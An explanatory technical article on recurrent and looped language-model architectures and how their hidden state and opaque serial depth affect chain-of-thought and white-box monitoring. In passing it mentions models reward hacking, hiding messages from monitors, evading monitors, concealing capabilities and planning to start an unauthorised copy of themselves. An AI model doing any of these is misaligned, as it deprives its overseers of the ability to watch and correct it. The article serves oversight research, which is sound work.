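# Recurrent and temporal state in language models and its effect on monitoring their behaviour

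## What internal state is and what a monitor can see of it

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose the next token, it needs some record of the tokens that came before. Transformers, the design behind nearly all leading systems, keep a separate record for every past token. Other models keep a recurrent state, a set of numbers that the model updates at each token. Some models keep both.

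The difference has become a safety question because researchers and developers now monitor models partly by reading their chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes as text before its answer. They can't read a recurrent state this way because it is a vector of numbers. Critics of recurrent models fear that it could hold a memory that behavioural tests would miss. A more hopeful view is that a compact state gives an auditor one well-defined object to inspect during long reasoning. Judging between these views requires some understanding of the mechanics, because ordinary transformers also carry many numbers that nobody can read directly.

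### The cache and the state

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. In an attention layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the tokens so far, turns the matches into weights, and takes the weighted sum of the values. The keys and values of past tokens stay the same as the text grows, so the software saves them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them at each step. *Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) attributes both the strength and the inefficiency of attention to this cache, which keeps the whole context uncompressed, so each new token takes more work than the last.

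Their alternative, Mamba, is a state-space model (SSM), a sequence model whose layers update a state of fixed size by a linear rule. At token $t$ the layer computes

$$h_t = A_t h_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t h_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the input to the layer, $h_t$ the state and $y_t$ the output. $A_t$ sets how much of the old state survives, $B_t$ how much of the new input enters, and $C_t$ what the layer reads out. Earlier SSMs used the same three settings for every token. Mamba computes them from the current token, and Gu and Dao call this selectivity. The token does not change $A_t$ directly. It sets a step size $\Delta_t$, and the retention factor is $\exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a negative number that training has fixed. A large step clears the state and takes in the current input; a small one preserves the state and passes over the input. With a single state number per channel (a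 channel is one coordinate of the layer's input) the rule reduces to

$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t$$

with a gate $g_t$ between 0 and 1. Writing and forgetting are then the same act.

Gu and Dao tested what the gates add by having models memorise and copy 16 tokens scattered at random among filler in a sequence of 4,096. A layer with fixed settings got 18.3 per cent right. The same architecture with token-dependent settings got 97.0 per cent, and the full Mamba design got 99.8. In another test, a two-layer Mamba had to recall which symbol had followed a given symbol earlier in the sequence. They trained it on sequences of 256 tokens, and it still answered perfectly at 1,048,576. The model was tiny and its vocabulary had only 16 symbols, so the result is weak evidence of how Mamba handles a novel or a codebase. But it shows that a fixed-size state can hold one relevant item across a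 million irrelevant ones, which matters when assessing the risk of delayed triggers.

If a channel keeps a fraction $a$ of its state at every step, a token's contribution shrinks to $a^n$ of its original size after $n$ steps, and halves every $\ln 2 / (-\ln a)$ steps. That is about 69 steps for $a = 0.99$ and 693 for $a = 0.999$. After 1,000 steps, the first channel has kept roughly 0.004 per cent of the contribution and the second 37 per cent. These factors are realistic, because Gu and Dao begin training with step sizes between 0.001 and 0.1, which for $A = -1$ gives retention factors from about 0.905 to 0.999. But the gates change the factor at every token, so no channel has a fixed half-life. The fraction of a contribution that remains is the product of all the factors since that token, so a single factor near zero erases almost all of it.

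A second family of recurrent layers came from linear attention, a simplification of the transformer's attention. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (Bouhadjar, Fabre and colleagues, 2026) treats the two families as one because both update a finite memory by a linear rule and then read it out. In linear attention, the state is a matrix $S$ that works as a lookup table. The layer writes a value $v_t$ under a key $k_t$ by adding the product $v_t k_t^\top$ to the table, and reads from the table by multiplying it by a query. If all the keys have length one and are at right angles to each other, looking up a key returns exactly the value written under it. But the number of such keys cannot exceed the dimension of the key space, and Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) point out in *Gated Delta Networks* that entries must therefore collide in longer texts.

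Something has to go, and the designs differ in what. Mamba-2, the successor to Mamba, shrinks the whole table before each write. *From Markov to Laplace* (2025), a study of how Mamba learns simple random sequences, describes the shrinkage as a decay factor between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. Every entry in the table fades at the same rate, useful or not. DeltaNet instead uses the delta rule, which erases the old value under the current key and writes a new one:

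$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

A lookup with the key $k_t$ (of length one) straight after the update returns $(1-\beta_t)$ times the old value plus $\beta_t$ times the new one. At $\beta_t = 1$ the new value replaces the old completely, and entries under keys at right angles to $k_t$ stay as they were. DeltaNet was slow to train until *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length* (2024) supplied an algorithm that processes many positions at once. Its other weakness is that it edits one entry at a time and cannot clear the table quickly when the subject changes. Gated DeltaNet, the design of Yang and colleagues, adds the missing control:

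$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\alpha_t(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top$$

With $\alpha_t$ near 0 the layer drops everything it held; with $\alpha_t$ near 1 it follows the pure delta rule.

When the delta rule fully overwrites a value, the old value is gone from that layer's table. An auditor who inspects only the final state won't find it there, although the tokens that wrote it are still in the text.

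### How much each one holds

Mamba-2.8B, a model with about 2.8 billion parameters, has 64 layers, an inner width of 5,120 channels and 16 state numbers per channel, according to a copy of its configuration file on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. Its state therefore holds 64 × 5,120 × 16 = 5,242,880 numbers, however long the text is. The layer count looks high for a model this small because two Mamba blocks take the place of one transformer layer, according to the notes to a copy of the Mamba code on GitHub.

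The natural comparison is Pythia-2.8B, a transformer that Gu and Dao used as a baseline. *Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 layers, a width of 2,560 and 32 attention heads for this model, and *Tending Towards Stability* (2024) lists 80 dimensions per head. For each token, every layer saves one key and one value, each with 32 × 80 = 2,560 numbers. The cache therefore grows by 2 × 32 × 2,560 = 163,840 numbers per token. It matches the size of Mamba's state after 32 tokens, about two sentences, and is 64 times as large at 2,048 tokens, the context length on which Pythia was trained. (Mamba also stores the past three inputs per channel for a convolution over four tokens, which adds 983,040 numbers, or six tokens' worth of cache.) Transformers whose heads share keys and values cache less per token, but their caches still grow.

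If "hidden memory" means unreadable numbers that influence the next token, an ordinary transformer has far more of it than a recurrent model. The important difference is that the transformer's cache stores its numbers by token, so an investigator can check which past position the model drew on, while the recurrent state mixes contributions from all positions into the same numbers.

### Three kinds of recurrence

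Mamba and Gated DeltaNet are recurrent over tokens, meaning that the state a layer computes at one token feeds into the same layer at the next. Software normally resets this state for each new conversation. In some experimental models, the recurrence runs across the whole stack of layers. These models feed the vector from the last layer back into the first as the next input, where an ordinary model would feed back a written token. This is one form of latent reasoning, which is multi-step reasoning carried out in vectors rather than text.

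Recurrence over layers happens within a single token. A looped transformer runs some of its layers several times before it emits each token. It may have no state like Mamba's and carry only an ordinary cache from one token to the next.

Recurrence across sessions needs neither of these. A system has it if it saves something when a conversation ends and reads it in a later one. An auditor can read saved notes in plain language, but a system that saves vectors has persistent opaque memory, even though its model can be a conventional transformer.

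People call all three "recurrent" or say that they have "memory", and then apply claims about one to another. A Mamba model whose state has just been cleared retains nothing from yesterday's conversation. A looped transformer may do more unseen computation per token without retaining anything that a plain transformer would not.

In models in use in 2026, recurrence over tokens is mostly found in hybrids, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones. Alibaba's Qwen3-Next combines attention with Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0 combines it with Mamba-2. Anyone can check the layers of these two models because their weights are open, but the public often has to guess at the layers of closed models. The argument for mixing them is that each kind of layer covers a weakness of the other. Bouhadjar and colleagues compared several recurrent designs with attention on small artificial grammars,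 and attention did better where the task needed long memory, because its capacity grows with the length of the text. In the original Mamba experiments, however, adding attention layers improved language modelling only slightly, which surprised Gu and Dao.

### Three ways to watch a model

The oldest method is behavioural evaluation, in which testers give a model tasks and judge it only by its inputs and outputs. This works on any architecture, but testers try only some of the possible inputs. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) observes that developers have so far mostly argued that a model is safe because it failed dangerous tasks and is therefore unable to cause the harm. Behavioural evaluation gives less evidence of safety as models begin to pass those tasks.

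In a newer method, an automated monitor, usually another language model, reads the model's chain of thought and flags suspicious passages for blocking or review. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) reports that models which exploit flaws in their training or follow malicious instructions often say so openly in their reasoning, for example by writing "Let's hack". Monitoring the chain of thought has also exposed faulty tests, such as those in which the model recognised that it was being evaluated.

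White-box monitoring reads a model's internal activations or the state itself. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier trained to detect one property from the activations, such as whether a statement is false. Activation patching copies activations from one run into another to test whether they cause a behaviour. The logit lens turns intermediate activations into the words they would predict. Korbak and colleagues judge that interpretability needs further breakthroughs before people can use it to oversee AI agents reliably.

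All three serve monitorability, which is how well an observer can tell, from what is visible, the properties of a model's behaviour that matter. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines this precisely. A set $N$ of intermediate values from the computation is monitorable for a condition $C$, such as "the answer contains a deliberate error", if someone who has the input and $N$ can work out whether $C$ holds of the final response. In practice $N$ is nearly always the chain of thought. The paper describes three sorts of test that Guan and colleagues built in 2025. In each, a classifier reads the reasoning and must determine whether the experimenters had altered the prompt, which steps led to a correct answer, or whether the response has some property. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*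 (2025) takes a less demanding approach, in which a language model grades the text for legibility and coverage, roughly whether a reader can follow the reasoning and whether all the needed reasoning is there.

Nothing in the definition requires $N$ to be text. A recurrent state could serve, provided that somebody can answer questions from it.

### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

Confidence in reading the chain of thought rests on an argument about the transformer's architecture, set out by Korbak and colleagues. An activation at layer 10 can draw on layer 9 at the same token and at earlier ones, but never on a higher layer. A model with 32 layers therefore gets only 32 layers' worth of successive steps for each token, however long the preceding text is. To build further on a result from the top layer, it has to emit a token and take that token back in at the bottom layer, so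 any sufficiently long chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text.

The architectural part of the argument guarantees only that the information is in the text, not that a human can understand it, since a model could in principle give the tokens private meanings. Korbak and colleagues add an empirical premise, that training on vast amounts of human writing gives models a strong tendency to use words as people do. They combine the two into what they call the externalized reasoning property: for sufficiently hard tasks, a transformer must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default people can understand it.

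They distinguish this necessity from a propensity to think out loud. On easy tasks a model may write out its reasoning without needing to, and a monitor can use that text, but training pressure could remove the habit. Necessity is a more robust basis for monitoring, but it also has limits. The argument shows only that some of the reasoning appears in text, and the incriminating part may be missing. Some harmful acts take little reasoning. And as models manage more within a single pass through the layers, fewer tasks will force them to write their reasoning out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues add that a transformer can in theory hide messages in its text that no monitor could detect, and they expect that deliberate training towards this would eventually succeed.

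Each kind of recurrence affects the wiring half of the argument differently. In a Mamba or Gated DeltaNet layer, information still moves only up and to the right, because the state takes its input from the layer below and from its own past, but the rightward path runs through a state that the layer transforms again at every token. Looping makes the stack taller, so more steps fit between one written token and the next. Feeding vectors from the top of the stack back to the bottom opens the downward path that the argument rules out, which damages the argument more than any other change within a session. Opaque memory across sessions lets the results of one run enter another without ever being written as text. Korbak and colleagues had these vector-based designs in mind when they warned that a latent reasoning model might not need to put any of its thoughts into words.

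### The replay argument

A state that no one has written down can still be one that anyone with the right materials can reconstruct. For a model that is recurrent over tokens, the reasoning goes like this:

1. At the start of a session the state has a known value, typically zero.
2. At each token, the new state depends only on the weights, the previous state and the current token. (The inputs from lower layers depend on the same things.)
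3. So the weights and the first token fix the first state, the weights and the first two tokens fix the second, and so on to the end.
4. Chance enters when the software samples the next token from the model's probabilities. The result of each draw is itself a token and stands in the transcript.

Within one session, the state is determined by the weights and the tokens the model has seen, so anyone with the weights and a complete transcript can reproduce it at every step. The same is true of a transformer's cache. A behavioural test that presents the same tokens in the same order will therefore put the model in the same state. Testers may well miss a long, unusual text that leads to a bad state, but transformers have this coverage problem too.

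Replay is also often the only practical way to obtain the states. At two bytes per number, Mamba-2.8B's state takes up about 10.5 megabytes, so saving a copy at each of 10,000 tokens would take about 105 gigabytes. The standard code for processing a whole text also doesn't return the intermediate states. Gu and Dao made it fast by keeping those states in the processor's small, fast memory and writing back only the outputs. An auditor who wants to see the intermediate states has to rerun the transcript with modified software.

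The charge of hidden memory now splits into three questions, with different answers for different systems.

A transcript determines the model's recurrent state only if it contains everything the model took in, including hidden instructions, the results of tool calls, and the full chain of thought where users see only a summary. Even then, the transcript is not enough if the service fails to clear the state between users. It is also not enough if the service drops old text from the transcript but lets the state run on. If the model uses stored vectors from earlier sessions, the auditor also needs those vectors or the whole history that produced them.

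Two exceptions are more technical. Some looped transformers start their loop from random numbers, so an auditor needs those numbers, or the seed that generated them, as well as the text. The other exception is rounding. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions affects the last digits, and that order can vary with the hardware and with how many requests the server handles at once. Recurrent layers can add further rounding differences. Gated DeltaNet, for example, can process a text in chunks or token by token, and these two procedures are mathematically equivalent but round differently. The errors should usually stay small, because a replay feeds in the recorded tokens, so a tiny difference cannot change the text, and a retention factor below one shrinks old errors along with old content. A replay therefore reproduces the state closely but not always exactly,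 and an auditor who needs an exact match also has to control the hardware and software.

Replay yields the state as millions of numbers without explaining what they mean. It also requires the model's weights, which outside auditors of a closed model seldom have. People who have the weights can try to interpret the state with probes, patching and similar tools. Experiments are needed to test whether these tools work as well on a recurrent state as on a transformer's activations, and whether what they find drives the model's behaviour.

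**How much unwritten computation can the state carry?** Even a perfect replay does not show how much reasoning happened between one readable step and the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure how much could happen as opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no human-readable step. The size of the state is a poor guide to this depth. Pythia's cache at 2,048 tokens holds 64 times as many numbers as Mamba's state, but the number of layers limits how long a chain of computation through that cache can get before it must pass through a written token.

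## How much a model can compute without writing it down

Opaque serial depth measures how far a computation can run before it has to pass through text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind based it on a measure from complexity theory that separates the work a computer can do in parallel from the work it has to do in order. They did this rather than count layers because "layer" is a loose term. A normalisation step could count as its own layer or as part of its neighbour, and an attention layer does more work in sequence than a single matrix multiplication.

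### Depth as the longest path

The measure applies to a network described as a circuit, in which wires carry numbers between simple operations called gates. A gate either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, multiplying them or keeping the larger one, or applies a function to one number. The depth of the circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. With one processor per gate, depth is also the time the computation takes, because gates that don't depend on each other's results can run at the same time.

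Because a gate takes at most two inputs, summing $n$ numbers takes $\log_2 n$ steps, rounded up. For eight numbers, four parallel additions in the first step leave four partial sums, two additions in the second step leave two, and one addition in the third step gives the total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through an example of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Every hidden neuron ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

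- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and applies the ReLU (1 step), which makes 2.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four inputs by their weights at the same time (1), adds the four products (2) and applies the ReLU (1), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies (1) and adds four products (2), which makes 3.

The depth is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Doubling the width of the hidden layers to eight neurons would raise the depth only to 11, because each of the two sums would need one more step.

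The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow only circuits whose size is polynomial in the number of the network's parameters. Without a size limit, a giant table listing the answer to every possible input would count, and such a table is shallow however hard the problem. Finding the shallowest allowed circuit is probably intractable for a real model, but any allowed circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound. Every depth figure for a real model is therefore an upper bound, and the model may do much less sequential reasoning than the figure suggests.

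Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through the circuit that avoids every node the analyst has marked as readable. In an ordinary language model, the readable nodes are the input and output tokens. When a transformer writes out a chain of thought, each token ends the opaque path, so ten thousand tokens of reasoning have the same opaque serial depth as the single pass that produces the last token.

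### The depth of a real model

Brown-Cohen and colleagues analysed four models from Gemma 3, Google's family of open-weight transformers. The smallest has about a billion parameters and 26 layers. They count 169 steps for each of the 22 layers that attend to only the latest 512 tokens, and $151 + 2\log_2 T$ steps for each of the other four, which attend to the whole text of $T$ tokens. Looking up the input token and predicting the next one add 48 steps. The total is $4370 + 8\log_2 T$, so doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps. At the maximum length of 32,768 tokens, the total is 4,490.

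| Model | Layers | Upper bound at maximum text length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

The largest of the four models has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Most of the extra parameters make the layers wider, and depth increases only logarithmically with width.

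These counts took hours of careful work per architecture, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that derives a bound from a model's code in seconds. Its bounds are about 28 per cent higher than the hand counts because it misses some shortcuts. They ran it on a mixture-of-experts model, a transformer that sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, with 11 billion parameters active per token. The program gave it a depth of 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that mixture-of-experts models are probably shallower than dense ones. However, layer count alone explains roughly two-thirds of the gap. The mixture-of-experts model had 28 layers and Gemma 48, and at Gemma's depth per layer, 28 layers would come to about 6,600. Developers who put parameters into parallel experts can use fewer layers, but they don't have to.

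### How depth grows in other designs

The same method gives growth rates for designs that nobody has yet built at scale. Let $L$ be the number of layers, $D$ the width of the activations, $T$ the number of tokens and $K$ the number of latent reasoning steps. Leaving out constant factors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues arrive at these bounds:

| Design | What carries results onward unread | Bound on opaque serial depth |
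|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Activations within one pass | $L(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Recurrent blocks | A state updated at every token | $(L+T)\log D$ |
| Continuous latent reasoning | The last layer's vector, fed back to the first | $LK(\log T + \log D)$ |
| Persistent opaque memory | Vectors saved from earlier runs | None in terms of $L$, $T$ and $D$ |

The bounds follow from how an opaque path can move through the model. The path can pass through at most $L$ layers, and recurrent blocks add at most $T$ steps to later token positions. Latent reasoning lets the path pass through all $L$ layers again at each of the $K$ steps. Persistent opaque memory has no such bound, because the stored vectors may already contain the results of any number of earlier runs.

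For a model with 60 layers and a width of 8,192 reading a text of 131,072 tokens, the transformer bound is 60 × (13 + 17) = 1,800, where 13 and 17 are the base-2 logarithms of the width and the text length. The bound for recurrent blocks is (131,072 + 60) × 13, or about 1.7 million, and the bound for 1,000 steps of latent reasoning is 1.8 million. These figures are rough because the bounds leave out constants, but by this estimate a Mamba model reading a long document would belong with the latent reasoning models.

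*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) instead lists Mamba and DeltaNet among the designs that raise depth only moderately above a transformer's. It uses its own version of the measure, called NLS depth, which the AI safety group Redwood Research first published on its blog in September 2026.

### Why linear updates are shallow

The two verdicts fit together once one looks at how linear updates combine. For a single state number, the update has the form $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$, where $b_t$ collects whatever the current token adds. Applying the updates for two tokens in turn gives

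$$h_2 = a_2(a_1h_0 + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2a_1)\,h_0 + (a_2b_1 + b_2)$$

This has the same form as a single update. One pair of numbers describes what a token does to the state, and another pair describes what two tokens do to it:

$$(a_1,\,b_1)\ \text{followed by}\ (a_2,\,b_2)\ \text{gives}\ (a_2a_1,\; b_2 + a_2b_1)$$

Suppose the state starts at 8, the first token has the pair (0.5, 4) and the second has (0.25, 1). Applying the pairs one at a time gives 0.5 × 8 + 4 = 8, then 0.25 × 8 + 1 = 3. The combined pair is (0.125, 2), which also gives 0.125 × 8 + 2 = 3.

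The grouping of the combinations doesn't matter as long as their order stays the same, so a computer need not work from left to right. For eight tokens it can proceed as follows:

1. Combine tokens 1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8, all at once.
2. Combine 1–2 with 3–4, and 5–6 with 7–8.
3. Combine 1–4 with 5–8.

If the state starts at zero, the second number of the final pair is the state after token 8. The states at the other tokens can be computed in the same three rounds. For token 7, the second round combines the pair for tokens 5–6 with the pair for token 7, and the third combines the pair for tokens 1–4 with the result. This method takes three sequential steps instead of eight for 8 tokens, and 17 instead of 131,072 for 131,072 tokens.

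Computer scientists call this procedure a parallel scan. *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017) applied it to recurrent networks, and *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) gives a four-token example in which two parallel steps replace four sequential ones. The scan performs more operations than the plain recurrence, but *PaPi* (2026) notes that the total work grows only in proportion to the length of the text.

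The scan works only if $a_t$ and $b_t$ don't depend on the state. In Mamba they depend on the layer's input at token $t$, which comes from the layer below. Once the lower layer has processed all the tokens, the next layer can compute every $(a_t, b_t)$ at once and scan them. Total depth then grows like $L(\log T + \log D)$, as in a transformer.

Every token a model has written is a readable node, and a shallow circuit can compute the next token from those tokens. The definition depends only on whether such a circuit exists, so it doesn't matter that the model can't scan tokens it hasn't written yet, or that its software updates the state one token at a time. Regrouping the calculation changes how the numbers are rounded, which Sheffield and colleagues expressly permit.

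DeltaNet needs more steps than Mamba because its retention factor is a matrix, $I - \beta_t k_tk_t^\top$. Combining two tokens means multiplying two matrices, and each entry of the product is a sum. With keys of 128 numbers, a plain circuit needs about nine steps per round, while Mamba needs two (a multiplication and an addition). Over 17 rounds, DeltaNet takes about 150 steps per layer and Mamba takes 34. An attention layer in the Gemma calculation also takes 34 steps for its sums over a text of this length.

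So Brown-Cohen and colleagues' linear bound holds for recurrent blocks in general, but it is far too high for those in Mamba and DeltaNet. Brown-Cohen and colleagues define depth by the shallowest circuit, so the lower figure is correct under their definition too.

### Where the shortcut fails

Two numbers can summarize any run of linear updates, but nonlinear updates generally have no compact summary. For example, suppose a rule doubles the state $h$ if it is below one half and otherwise replaces it with $2 - 2h$. The graph of this rule has two straight pieces. Applying the rule twice gives four pieces, and applying it eight times gives 256, so a piece-by-piece description of the run doubles in length with every token.

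A designer can make a nonlinear model run in a few rounds by building it as a tree. *Log-Depth Recurrent Language Modeling* (2026) does this with a small neural network that learns to merge two neighbouring summaries into one. But how the summaries are grouped affects the result, so this is a different model from an ordinary recurrence, not a fast way of running one.

Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026) state this contrast as theorems in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?* Any linear recurrent model can run in nearly logarithmic depth, which is about three times a transformer's depth for texts of 64,000 to a million tokens. Nonlinear models whose numbers have limited precision probably need depth of order $\log^2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. For the same texts, this gives 256 to 400, compared with 16 to 20 for a transformer. If the precision can grow faster with the length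 of the text, even that depth is not enough. "Probably" is needed here because the result depends on conjectures that most complexity theorists accept but nobody has proved.

For practical purposes, the appropriate depth bound for a large nonlinear state is $T$ rather than $\log^2 T$. The general method for achieving a depth of $\log^2 T$ amounts to tabulating what the updates do to every possible state. A language model's state can hold millions of numbers, so the table would far exceed the size limit of either measure.

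Merrill and colleagues also trained small models to test whether the theory predicts what they learn. In one task, the model is given a list of one-way links, with at most one out of each node, and must determine whether a path leads from a start to a target. All the models did well on graphs of up to 100 nodes, the size used in training. On graphs of up to 300 nodes, the nonlinear recurrent network stayed near perfect, while Mamba, DeltaNet and a transformer did substantially worse. In another task, the models had to multiply a long series of 3 × 3 matrices. DeltaNet did about as well as the nonlinear network, and Mamba and the transformer did much worse.

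The theory predicts this ordering. It puts Mamba in the same complexity class as the transformer, DeltaNet somewhat above them, and nonlinear recurrence above all three. Knowing that a model is recurrent is therefore not enough to judge its capacity for hidden reasoning. An auditor also needs to know whether the state's update is linear and, if so, whether its retention factor is a list of numbers or a full matrix.

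### Deciding what counts as readable

The calculation assumes a list of readable nodes, and changing the list can change the result a thousandfold. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose two ways to decide which nodes belong on it. One is to test whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the node alone. The monitorability tests described earlier do this, and stress tests do it more severely. In a stress test, researchers pick tasks that a model can solve only by writing out its reasoning, then look for prompts that let it solve them while evading a monitor. Models have so far struggled to evade monitors on such tasks, which supports treating the chain of thought as readable.

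The other way is to look at how training shaped the node. If training directly pushed it to imitate human writing or please human readers, and little else, its content should mean roughly what a person would take it to mean. An ordinary activation does not meet this standard. A reasoning model's chain of thought meets it less clearly than a plain chatbot's, because reinforcement learning has also rewarded it for being useful to the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this pressure is still weak compared with pre-training (the initial training on human text) but could grow. Where there is doubt, researchers can replace the reasoning with a paraphrase and see whether performance drops. A drop suggests that the wording carried something besides its ordinary meaning, although unfamiliar phrasing can also lower performance.

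Sheffield and colleagues harden the training-based approach into rules that a company can apply before it trains anything. They call a node natural-language-rooted (hence "NLS", for natural-language-rooted-node-separated) if it meets these conditions:

- Pre-training taught the model to produce human-understandable material at that node. Code and images count as well as text.
- The node emits only tokens that got their meaning from pre-training, apart from a few with an assigned meaning, such as an end-of-text marker.
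- The developer has not altered the model to treat those tokens as some other kind of data.
- Training sends no gradients back through the node. (Gradients are the signals that tell earlier parts of a network how to change so that later parts do better.)

The condition about other kinds of data rules out a latent reasoner whose vectors pass through a natural language autoencoder between steps. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models that turns activations into text and the text back into activations. A developer could claim that such a system reasons in English, but training would have optimised the text for reconstructing vectors, so the words might be an arbitrary code.

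The rules accept a chain of thought that reinforcement learning has turned into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues chose this deliberately, because nobody can judge legibility before training, and requiring it would give companies a reason to train the reasoning to look legible, which might make it less honest. A low NLS depth therefore guarantees only that the reasoning passes through tokens. Finding out whether anyone can follow those tokens requires monitorability tests on the finished model.

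The two groups disagree about token superpositions, where a model feeds itself a weighted mixture of several candidate words instead of picking one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the mixture as readable because it consists of ordinary tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues don't, because such mixtures did not appear in pre-training. For a chain of 1,000 superposed steps, Brown-Cohen and colleagues' rule gives the depth of a single pass, and Sheffield and colleagues' rule gives 1,000 times as much. The choice of rule therefore affects the result far more than any refinement of the circuit arithmetic could.

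### What the numbers look like under NLS depth

Sheffield and colleagues also let each gate compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, and they cap the circuit at $10^{26}$ gates. These more powerful gates shorten the path because one gate can, for instance, take in two 16-bit activations packed into one number, or do a multiplication and an addition together. They also run much of the normalisation in parallel with other work. Their bound for Gemma 3 1B is 1,954, less than half the 4,490 that Brown-Cohen and colleagues give for the same model. A depth figure therefore means little without the rules used to calculate it. For models with secret architectures, Sheffield and colleagues recommend reporting depth as a multiple of a known model's, much as OpenAI has placed the depth of its GPT-6 Astra within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

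For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and text length $S$, they give the approximation

$$\text{NLS depth} \approx L\,\bigl(4\lceil\log_2 d\rceil + \lceil\log_2 S\rceil + 17\bigr)$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For Gemma 3 1B it gives 1,976, close to the detailed count. For the 60-layer model from before, it gives

$$60 \times (4\times13 + 17 + 17) = 60 \times 86 = 5{,}160$$

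Looping the whole stack four times per token raises this figure to 20,640, and reasoning for 1,000 latent steps raises it to 5.16 million. Doubling the length of the text adds only 60.

Sheffield and colleagues found no NLS depth above 17,000 among open-weight models that reason in text. In these models, depth has risen with roughly the fourth root of the number of active parameters. Combining this with past growth in training compute, they project that depth in ordinary transformers will increase by about 22 per cent a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about seven years and a thousandfold increase about 34. A developer could achieve either increase in a single generation by changing the architecture. *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if a looped model reuses cache slots between loops, early loops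 at one token can read the results of late loops at the previous token. Depth then grows with the length of the text, even though the number of loops per token stays fixed.

Kimi-K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is one of two open-weight models that stand out for their depth per layer. It uses Kimi Delta Attention, a relative of Gated DeltaNet. The matrix scan worked out above suggests this should add depth, and Sheffield and colleagues do find significantly more per layer than in standard transformers. Kimi-K3 is also their one recent exception to the finding that open models have barely deepened since GPT-4. They consider this somewhat concerning for monitorability, but less so than if Moonshot had reached the same depth by stacking more layers. That seems right, since the additional steps only combine linear updates, whereas each new layer adds attention and a nonlinear transformation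 with its own weights.

A flaw in the longest-path measure is that it counts a trivial operation the same way as one that draws on millions of weights. For example, each of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 61 layers twice runs a routine called Sinkhorn-Knopp, which repeatedly rescales a small table of numbers until its rows and columns balance. Each run adds 100 steps, for a total of 61 × 2 × 100 = 12,200. But a run takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it can't contain a plan.

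The routine doesn't fully explain the outlier, however. Sheffield and colleagues report that the deepest path without it is only 25 per cent shorter. Since the original depth was at least 12,200, the remaining path must have at least 9,150 steps, or 150 per layer, compared with 86 per layer in the worked example. Something else in DeepSeek's design also produces a long path, and anyone who wants to dismiss the figure as an artefact would need to identify it.

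Sheffield and colleagues suggest making individual exceptions for such cases, or allowing gates large enough to perform the whole routine in one step. They would prefer a future measure that weights each path by the amount of computation along it. This would also help assess how much the extra steps in Kimi-K3 can accomplish.

### Does depth predict hidden reasoning?

The worry behind the measure is that an ambitious harmful plan takes many dependent steps. In one of Sheffield and colleagues' examples, a model trying to start an unauthorised copy of itself would have to form a strategy, find the obstacles and revise the strategy. Complexity theory lends this some support, because under widely believed conjectures certain planning problems cannot be solved by a shallow circuit of reasonable size. But those results concern the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, and a given act of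 sabotage may be an easy case.

The natural check is to test models without a chain of thought. *Think Fast* (Gould, Ward and colleagues, 2026) estimates the length of the tasks that frontier models can complete this way. Sheffield and colleagues welcome such measurements and concede that they come closer than circuit depth to the property people care about, but find the results hard to interpret. A model that fails without written reasoning may be incapable, or it may not try hard to find the answer when told to reply at once. Fine-tuning can draw out more effort. But heavy fine-tuning may teach the model new skills, while light fine-tuning may miss a model that is hiding what it can do. These measurements also can't be made before training, when a developer chooses the architecture.

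Another problem with comparing such scores with layer counts across existing models is that deeper models also tend to have more parameters and more training. A model with more layers might do better without written reasoning because it has memorised more or learned better shortcuts. To isolate depth, an experimenter would have to train models that differ in their number of layers but match in size and data. Merrill and colleagues' small models come closest to a controlled test, and their results matched the predictions from circuit theory. But those experiments compared kinds of update on two artificial tasks, so they support the distinction between linear and nonlinear states better than they support any particular estimate of how much hidden reasoning each extra layer allows.

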